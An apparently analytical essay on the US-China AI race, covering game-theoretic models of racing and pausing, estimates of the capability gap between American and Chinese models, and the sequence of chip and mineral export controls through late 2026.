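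The argument assumes that the rival will accelerate, which Tan calls "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This assumption rules out tit-for-tat. Tan writes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model an earlier moment, when both players can still choose whether to race. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first.

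Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cover both situations. They ask whether a country could favour a moratorium on superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word, out of self-interest alone. The answer depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. They distinguish four "worlds":

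- In Preemption, both countries race because they fear defeat more than disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do so.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard uses the chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause, and neither would race even if the other did.

Safe Harmony can't occur in the small game above, because a country that pauses there never wins. But suppose a country that pauses has a 20 percent chance of winning, perhaps because the technology is harder than the racer thought. Pausing then lowers the risk of disaster a little, which is enough to remove the cancellation effect. Pausing becomes the better choice, even against a racer, once C exceeds 7.5.

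Roussel and colleagues also describe *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), in which Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They argue that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states, because a race brings the greatest danger of losing control of AI and of war between great powers. This goes further than the four-world model, in which racing is also rational if leaders judge the harm from a disaster to be low enough. A leader can accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about the danger and still race if he is convinced that the other side will.

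Even Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium at present. They expect that room to grow as people become more worried about losing control of AI, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. One poll found that 64 percent of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show it is safe. A moratorium would depend just as much on leaders in Beijing, whose beliefs are hard to learn from such polls.

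### Pacing the race, and what each side can see

A rival's decision to race or pause may depend on what it sees the other side do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of this in 2026. The players are two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might extend to competition between the United States and China.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. Only further development risks a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent with a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later the risk exceeds the gain, and each firm then wants to stop if the other does too.

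Two rational firms that see each other's decisions immediately will stop racing before disaster strikes, because each knows that if it stops, the other will notice and prefer to stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, however, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. If detection is fairly quick but imperfect, both eventually stop, but later than they should, because each would like the other to stop first.

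Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection can do harm. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both wait, and the equilibrium in which both stop early disappears. Even faster detection can bring that equilibrium back.

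The second model allows for a slowdown that either side can reverse. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a steady speed g, while firms can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A disaster can happen whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A firm can "pace" (keep level with safety research) or race at full speed.

A firm's profits grow by a rate α as its own capability rises, and fall by a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Let r be the rate at which it discounts future profits, and λ the steady risk of disaster that would make racing as costly as it really is. If two level firms pace forever, each gets, per unit of its current profit,

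P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, each gets

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing together is better for both when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). That doesn't yet make a firm slow down against a rival that keeps racing. Doing so would cost it profit growth of (1 − g)α, and it accepts this only if λ is larger still. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, there are three cases:

| Risk λ | What can happen in equilibrium |
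|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In an example with λ = 0.9 and r = 3, two firms get 0.40 each if they pace together and 0.345 each if they race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its racing rival catches up and then races again. Both firms prefer pacing together to racing, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced too. This is again a stag hunt, except that the firms choose speeds instead of one of two actions.

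In this model, unlike in Tan's, a large enough danger stops constant racing, because the danger depends on the leader's position. If the leader slows down, both firms are safer until the laggard catches up, even if the laggard never slows down in return. The laggard cannot make both firms safer by slowing down alone. If the model fits the two countries at all, the United States, as long as it is ahead, has more reason than China to slow down first.

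Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival learns of an advance only after a delay. During a delay of length L, a firm that has secretly gone back to racing builds up a lead of (1 − g)L. In the example above, two firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time (which don't correspond to months or years) when the risk is a constant 0.9, and at most 0.09 when it is 0.6. So when the risk is moderate, even a short period of secrecy is enough to undo restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators follow their internal research.

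Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found the opposite. The two results are compatible because information about capability can frighten both sides by revealing that the race is close, while information about what the rival is doing lets each side reward restraint. The same piece of news may do both, as when an American agency learns that a Chinese lab has a very strong model and is holding it back.

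### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

A lab may hurry because it wants its profits soon, because others bear most of the risk, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026) separates these motives using a model of three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

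Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. If one rule bound all three labs and maximized their joint value, 0.25 points of accumulated risk would do. A racing lab demands about 8.3 points, and these have three sources:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, as later profits are worth less.
- 0.5 points come from the risk to others. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, so it requires three times the reduction.
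- 7.5 points come from the contest, since arriving earlier takes some of the chance of winning away from the other labs.

At racing speed, the period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75 percent. Under the common rule, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6 percent. One lab that adopts the slow pace alone achieves 27 percent of that reduction in risk, because the other two slow down only partly. If every lab devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because the labs also race harder. Stafford and colleagues describe this kind of risk compensation, though here the extra safety effort still reduces the risk overall. For similar reasons, the White House Accord of September 2026, which requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, leaves the race as fast as before in this model.

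Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The other two motives can't explain such a speed, so the contest makes up the difference. The result is therefore not evidence that over 90 percent of the hurry in the real industry comes from the contest. The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the risk to others has been removed closes only 39 percent. If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the figures are 69 and 20 percent.

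The separation still helps distinguish domestic causes from a reaction to China. Discounting would make a lab hurry even if it had no competitors, and the competition here is among labs in one country, so both belong with the constant terms in Richardson's equations.

### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also applies the model of AI progress to countries. The leader is six months ahead, and 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and needs twelve months to catch up. A leader can therefore pause alone for about twice as long as its lead suggests. If the leader only slows down, and does so late in the race, the follower can draw level when both have very capable systems. This can raise the risk for the whole world even as it lowers the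 leader's.

A joint pause is more promising but gets harder to keep, because both countries go on adding computing power while they hold back capability research. The longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could match the leader's paused capabilities by secretly restarting research. It would need twelve months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. The leader would have that much time to discover the breach and respond, so deterring cheating requires more monitoring as the time shortens.

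In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once this window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the first day. If both countries also do matched and verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25. At the outset, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

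In the simple repeated game, the chance of another round stayed constant, but in Gan's model the countries have less time left to retaliate with each month that passes, even though neither has done anything wrong. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. The limits above are all well short of five years, so a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in computing power.

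### Prizes, beliefs and data

In most of these models, a smaller prize or a more bearable defeat makes racing less attractive. In the small game about a shared disaster, suppose the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing. Each country will then pause if the other does once C exceeds 1.33, instead of 2.33. In Gan's model of the three labs, cutting the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's value lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Governments can't easily change the prize, but they may well have misjudged it.

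Differing beliefs about the danger are harder to deal with, because most of these models assume that both sides face the same danger and know it. If American officials thought the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's second model was above the upper limit, and Chinese officials thought it was below the lower one, each side would expect the wrong response from the other. Washington might then slow down, believing that Beijing was certain to follow.

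The numbers in these models come mostly from judgment. Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh chose theirs to illustrate the mechanism. Gan fitted both models to estimates in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months and the 75 percent risk, and calls the results illustrative. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk on surveys of experts, in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome such as a permanent loss of human control. Those responses are consistent with 15 percent but also with many other values. No measurement supports Roussel and colleagues' figure for the cost of disaster, on which the case for a moratorium depends most.

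These calibrations don't use the record of how Washington and Beijing have responded to each other, but experiments can at least show how players behave in a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game where two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice earns more in every round but raises the company's own risk of a disaster. People's strategies varied more, while the language models' were more extreme. If officials differ from one another as much as the people in the experiment did, a model that treats each country as a single rational player omits much of what decides a race.

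## How each side judges the other's progress and intentions

Governments have to judge their rivals from test scores, chip counts and speeches, and their beliefs can change in a day. In most race models, by contrast, each side either knows its rival's strength or learns of the rival's moves after a fixed delay.

Until mid-July 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its model Kimi K3. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks (standard tests) that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put China's lag at perhaps three to five months, down from the usual estimate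 of six to nine. A week later the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing attacks on software, while the top American models averaged 76 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

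### Estimates of the gap

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, gives one of the smallest estimates of the American lead. Its 2026 edition put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The previous edition took its figure from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and leading models score around 1,500. If the 2026 edition did the same, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is close to parity in chat, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can work alone for hours.

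The US government's testing center gets a larger gap with a method borrowed from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The center estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best match all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in time, the center looks for the American model that DeepSeek's most resembles, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier.

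DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of two months. The company selected its tests, while CAISI committed to a list in advance and included tests that nobody could have trained on. An official in Beijing might still distrust a rival government's examiners, but anyone can repeat the public part of the work because DeepSeek published the model's weights. By July the lag looked shorter, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model released in June with an American one from the previous December.

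The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models were four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. This isn't quite the same comparison, though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. The four-month figure makes sense if progress has recently been much faster. When the frontier speeds up, a follower's lag in months can shrink even if the gap in ability doesn't.

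Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap has broadly held since. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Moonshot model from October matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated computer networks.

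Most careful estimates of the gap between released models lie between four and nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the upper figure. Some of the spread comes from timing. If every Chinese flagship matches a four-month-old American model on release day, and a new one appears every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten and then drops back to four. An analyst who writes just after a release will therefore be more alarmed than one who writes just before the next.

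### Scores, chips and users

Changing the test can move the estimated gap between American and Chinese models as much as changes in the models themselves. On October 26, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). By December 8, the gap was 18 points and no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

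China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in early October that the gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The gap then grew by 15 points, though Chinese models had not got worse. Artificial Analysis changed its scoring to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. In little more than a month after that, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. So about nine of the 15 added points seem to come from the new scoring and six from new models.

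CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why the choice of test matters so much. The scores are percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | GPT-5.5 (American, public) | Mythos Preview (American, restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
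| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The first two tests are too easy to separate the models. An index of such tests will show near-parity however far apart the models are on harder work.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, may also inflate Chinese scores. The chairmen of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), and the White House science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak hacking results as support for the charge. That is plausible, since American models often refuse to write attacks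 and so leave fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may have put less work into hacking, and by October its next model had reached the level American frontier models had reached in June.

The gap in chips is far larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. A lag of a few months is compatible with that ratio because ideas are easier to copy than to discover. Chips matter more for future progress, because they limit how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve.

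Which country's AI is used more depends on which users are counted. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026) reports that Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of worldwide downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over a year, while ChatGPT remained far ahead among consumers worldwide. It predicts that Chinese developers will need one to two years to catch up in long, complex programming tasks, and two to four to win steady business from companies around the world. A Chinese planner concerned with factories and an American general concerned with hacking can disagree about who is ahead even if both read the evidence correctly.

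### Models that outsiders can't see

Most of these estimates compare released models, but labs use their newest systems internally before releasing them. If Chinese models trail by seven months in public, and American labs hold theirs back for four months and Chinese labs for one, the real gap is ten months. A Chinese developer who compares their lab's unreleased model with the best American model on sale will see a gap of six months. An American developer who compares an unreleased model with the best released Chinese one will see a lead of 11 months. Both overrate their own side, and neither can find the error without knowing how long the other side holds its models back. Officials may know less than their own companies do, since the American government's voluntary process offers at most 30 days of access before a release.

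Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Counting this one restricted model nearly doubles the gap on the browser test in the table, where GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 behind Mythos Preview.

A model can also provoke a reaction in a country that has no access to it. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and didn't get it. People in China, who knew the model mostly from its maker's description, worried about the country's own defences and felt a new urgency to develop comparable offensive tools at home.

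Washington has found it easier to judge the other side's progress, because Chinese labs publish the weights of so many of their models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which no Chinese agency can do with a closed American model. This access may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese labs said they had felt no pressure to close them. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that even with open weights to study, the United States and its allies lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese progress when DeepSeek surprised them in early 2025.

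### Is China racing?

American politicians in both parties often describe AI as a race with China, and so do companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell as saying "we want to win against China". OpenAI has described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. In July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. A few days later China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for international cooperation and help for developing countries.

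The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* compares the American and Chinese AI plans and finds Chinese rhetoric generally less explicit about racing, partly from conviction and partly for diplomatic reasons. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American plan is largely a programme for domestic industry and the Chinese one is addressed to the world. Speaking to a domestic audience, the Politburo, in April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the Party to "win the advantage" in AI.

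*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West, and many of those who tell it stand to gain from investment or looser rules. In his view, the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly among American companies. He considers the fiction dangerous because it serves to justify progress at any cost.

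The point about motives is a good reason to check the story, but not proof that it is false, because a chip-maker can profit from a real threat.

Several observers of Chinese policy agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh about Beijing's priorities. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national target. The government does set targets for adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan calls for 70 percent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* treats these numbers as aspirations. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

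Others reply that China can pursue both adoption and AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites Xi's Politburo speech, local AGI programmes that began in 2020 and Shanghai's classification of AGI research into subfields. On this view, widespread use brings in money and political legitimacy, while frontier research secures independence from foreign technology. CSET goes further and considers it confirmed that there is a race to AGI and that the national government is taking part. American Affairs also reports that the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2) have said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Brookings names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as fellow believers.

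These facts are better evidence of ambition than of an arms race. The local programmes predate ChatGPT and most American talk about beating China, so at least part of the ambition is homegrown. A founder's mission is also not a state programme, and the best evidence of a state race would be a crash effort that pooled chips, money and researchers. None has come to light, but this is only moderate evidence of indifference, because a country short of chips might spend little on giant models even if it badly wanted to win.

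Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. This cautious conclusion seems about right.

### How a worst-case reading comes true

Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that China is racing to AGI at 30 percent, and then reads Xi's words about winning the advantage. Suppose also that a leader racing to AGI would have a 90 percent chance of saying this, and a leader who wanted AI in every factory would have a 60 percent chance. The analyst should then raise the estimate to 39 percent, which leaves a 61 percent chance that China would show restraint if the United States did. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, restraint is worthwhile when that chance is above one third.

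A worst-case American planner takes the speech as proof and recommends racing. Chinese analysts then see the United States build faster and tighten its controls, which is much stronger evidence than a speech. If they also recommend racing, the American planner will seem to have been right. American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet weapons in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Satellites eventually let them count the missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted so easily.

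Planning for the worst can still be rational. The one-third threshold is based on a score of 0 for a country whose restraint the rival exploits. If being overtaken scored −9 instead, restraint would make sense only with at least a five-in-six chance that the rival would return it, and the careful analyst would recommend racing too. Two people who agree about what China is doing can therefore disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks second place would be a catastrophe.

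Better evidence would come from actions that a country racing for AGI would take but a country focused on adopting AI would not. If Beijing merged its leading labs, moved scarce chips from serving customers to a few huge training runs, or set a date for AGI in a national plan, American analysts should worry much more. If the chips kept serving hospitals, factories and phone apps, that worry should fade. A decision to stop releasing the weights of China's best open models would be harder to interpret, since a government might do that to win a race, to keep hacking tools from criminals or to copy the American restrictions on Mythos.

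Chinese analysts could apply a similar test to Washington by asking whether American companies slow down when China falls further behind. If the companies speed up regardless of what China does, they are probably racing each other.

Much of this evidence lies inside companies and ministries, and the two countries disagree about how to obtain it. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, while Chinese officials tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation. An American request for data that would calm American fears can therefore look to Chinese officials like another attempt at containment. Xiao suggests starting with less sensitive information, such as reports of AI failures and accidents.

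## How capability moves are answered with chips, minerals, open models and weapons

Moves over chips and minerals are better documented than most moves in AI, because both governments publish dated export controls and usually give a reason for them. The table pairs the main steps by date, but this does not prove that the first step in a pair caused the second.

| First step | Next step by the other side | Delay |
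|---|---|---|
| The US restricts AI chips and chip-making tools (October 7, 2022) | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium (July 3, 2023) | 9 months |
| The US closes loopholes in its chip rules (October 17, 2023) | China restricts graphite (October 20) | 3 days |
| The US adds memory chips and more tools (December 2, 2024) | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 3) | 1 day |
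| The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model (January 20, 2025) | The US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip (April) | 3 months |
| The US allows H20 sales again (July 2025) | Chinese officials discourage companies from buying it | Weeks |
| The US restricts Chinese use of data centers abroad (November 16, 2026) | China extends a pause in its minerals ban (November 24) | 8 days |

### Chips for minerals

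The 2022 rules required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the tools for making them. Officials would normally refuse a licence if a Chinese-owned factory made processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave military and human rights reasons for the rules, stating that China used such technology to build weapons, speed up command decisions and monitor its own citizens.

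President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, but in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". According to *Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the aim was to slow China's development sharply or even stop it. Beijing therefore had grounds to see the rules as an attack on its economy as well as its military.

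American officials did not think they had moved first. Sullivan described a competitor determined to overtake the United States, and a Commerce official cited China's goal, set in a 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. Whether the October 2022 chip export controls were a first move or a response depends on the starting date one chooses.

China first complained to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. From August 2023 it required exporters to get a licence for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* puts China's share of world production at 90 percent for gallium and 60 percent for germanium. China said the curbs were meant to protect its security and national interests, according to AFP's *China slaps export curbs on essential chip-making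 metals* (2023). Three days later the commerce ministry said they did not target any particular country (AFP's *China says critical metals curbs 'not targeting' any country* (2023)). But analysts quickly interpreted them as a response to Washington, as Lv and Goh (2023) reported in *Beijing jabs in US-China tech fight with chip material export curbs*.

They were probably right, though the nine-month delay may be misleading. The Netherlands had announced limits on chip-making tools three days before the Chinese curbs, and Japan's took effect that month. China may have been responding more to America's allies joining in than to the American rules.

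Later responses came much faster. On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and of more chip-making equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). It also banned all sales to the American military of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Because the response came within a day, Beijing had probably anticipated the controls and decided in advance how to retaliate.

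China's minerals curbs did hurt. Its antimony shipments fell by 97 percent and prices rose by 200 percent after it first restricted the mineral in September 2024, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. American firms had already lost nearly all of that supply before the December ban, so for antimony the ban was mostly a signal.

### DeepSeek, the H20 and the H200

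DeepSeek's R1 worked through problems step by step and did about as well as OpenAI's best public model of that type, apparently at a much lower cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for wider export controls and better enforcement, but also urged the government to prepare for the controls to fail, according to CyberScoop. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models, and suspected it of using tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips (HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*).

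In the same week, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese buyers had spent almost $18 billion on H20s since 2024, for computing power equal to about 220,000 of Nvidia's stronger H100 chips.

There is little evidence that the licence requirement was an answer to R1. The committee's report came too late to have caused it. The government's stated worry was that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers, and officials had discussed restricting the H20 before R1 came out. Washington was also loosening other controls. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that limited access to AI chips worldwide, and it did not replace the rule until November 2026 (Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI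 chips* (2026)). R1 mainly became evidence in an existing argument. Opponents of the controls said it proved that the controls had failed, while supporters said it proved that they were too weak.

The H20 requirement lasted three months. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied its reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which suggests that the mineral controls had worked. He also said the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip and selling it would keep Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the chip, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Something similar happened with the much stronger H200. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. According to press reports the next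 month, Beijing first told customs officers to turn the chip away, then approved a limited batch for a few large companies.

Beijing turned away the H20s after Washington lifted its ban. Lifting a ban looks like restraint, so a country that simply copied its rival's last move would have bought the chips. Beijing may have wanted to save the market for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, or may really have feared hidden flaws, and Lutnick's remark probably made it less willing to buy. It later accepted some H200s, which fits a policy of buying abroad only what Chinese industry can't yet make.

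### The truce and the November rule

China limited rare earth exports in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, but its much broader limits in October followed a technology measure. On September 29, Washington had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it, and China responded ten days later. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the blacklist extension and the October limits for a year. China also suspended its December 2024 ban. This is the best example in the record of the two countries matching restraint with restraint, and it came after each had found that the other could hurt it.

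The truce survived China's decision in June 2026 to add ten American firms to its export control list and restrict government purchases from 46 (Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). A new American rule tested it harder on November 16, as Trump left for Shenzhen to meet Xi. The rule requires data centers anywhere in the world to have a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up in China.

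China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause in its minerals ban end on November 27, but the ministry extended the pause three days early, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

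China let a defection pass, which counts as generosity in a repeated game. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing still had many options and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University called the pause a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing could use if the next American step went further.

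### Two steps under the four checks

China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States passes three of the four checks for a real reaction. It came one day after the American controls, and its size and form also fit. The United States claims authority over some chips that foreign companies make abroad, and China likewise threatened anyone in any country who passes the banned minerals on to an American buyer. Domestic causes explain little, because a ban on a single customer reduces Chinese producers' sales and does almost nothing to conserve the minerals. Only the stated reason is weak, since the notice mentions national security and nonproliferation but not chips. That omission deserves little weight after the ministry's denial in 2023.

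The American rule of November 2026 is a weaker example of tit-for-tat, although its stated reason concerns China directly. The Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips abroad, but they had been doing so for years, and no new Chinese step explains the date. Domestic events explain it better. Reuters describes a department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Journalists had linked Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to missing chips, and the Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Commerce Department, and the administration was divided over chip sales (Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026)).

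The rule's scope is hard to judge because it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and two of China's leading AI developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, are in those businesses. The rule clearly targeted China, but American politics seems to have determined its timing.

### Open models as an answer to scarce chips

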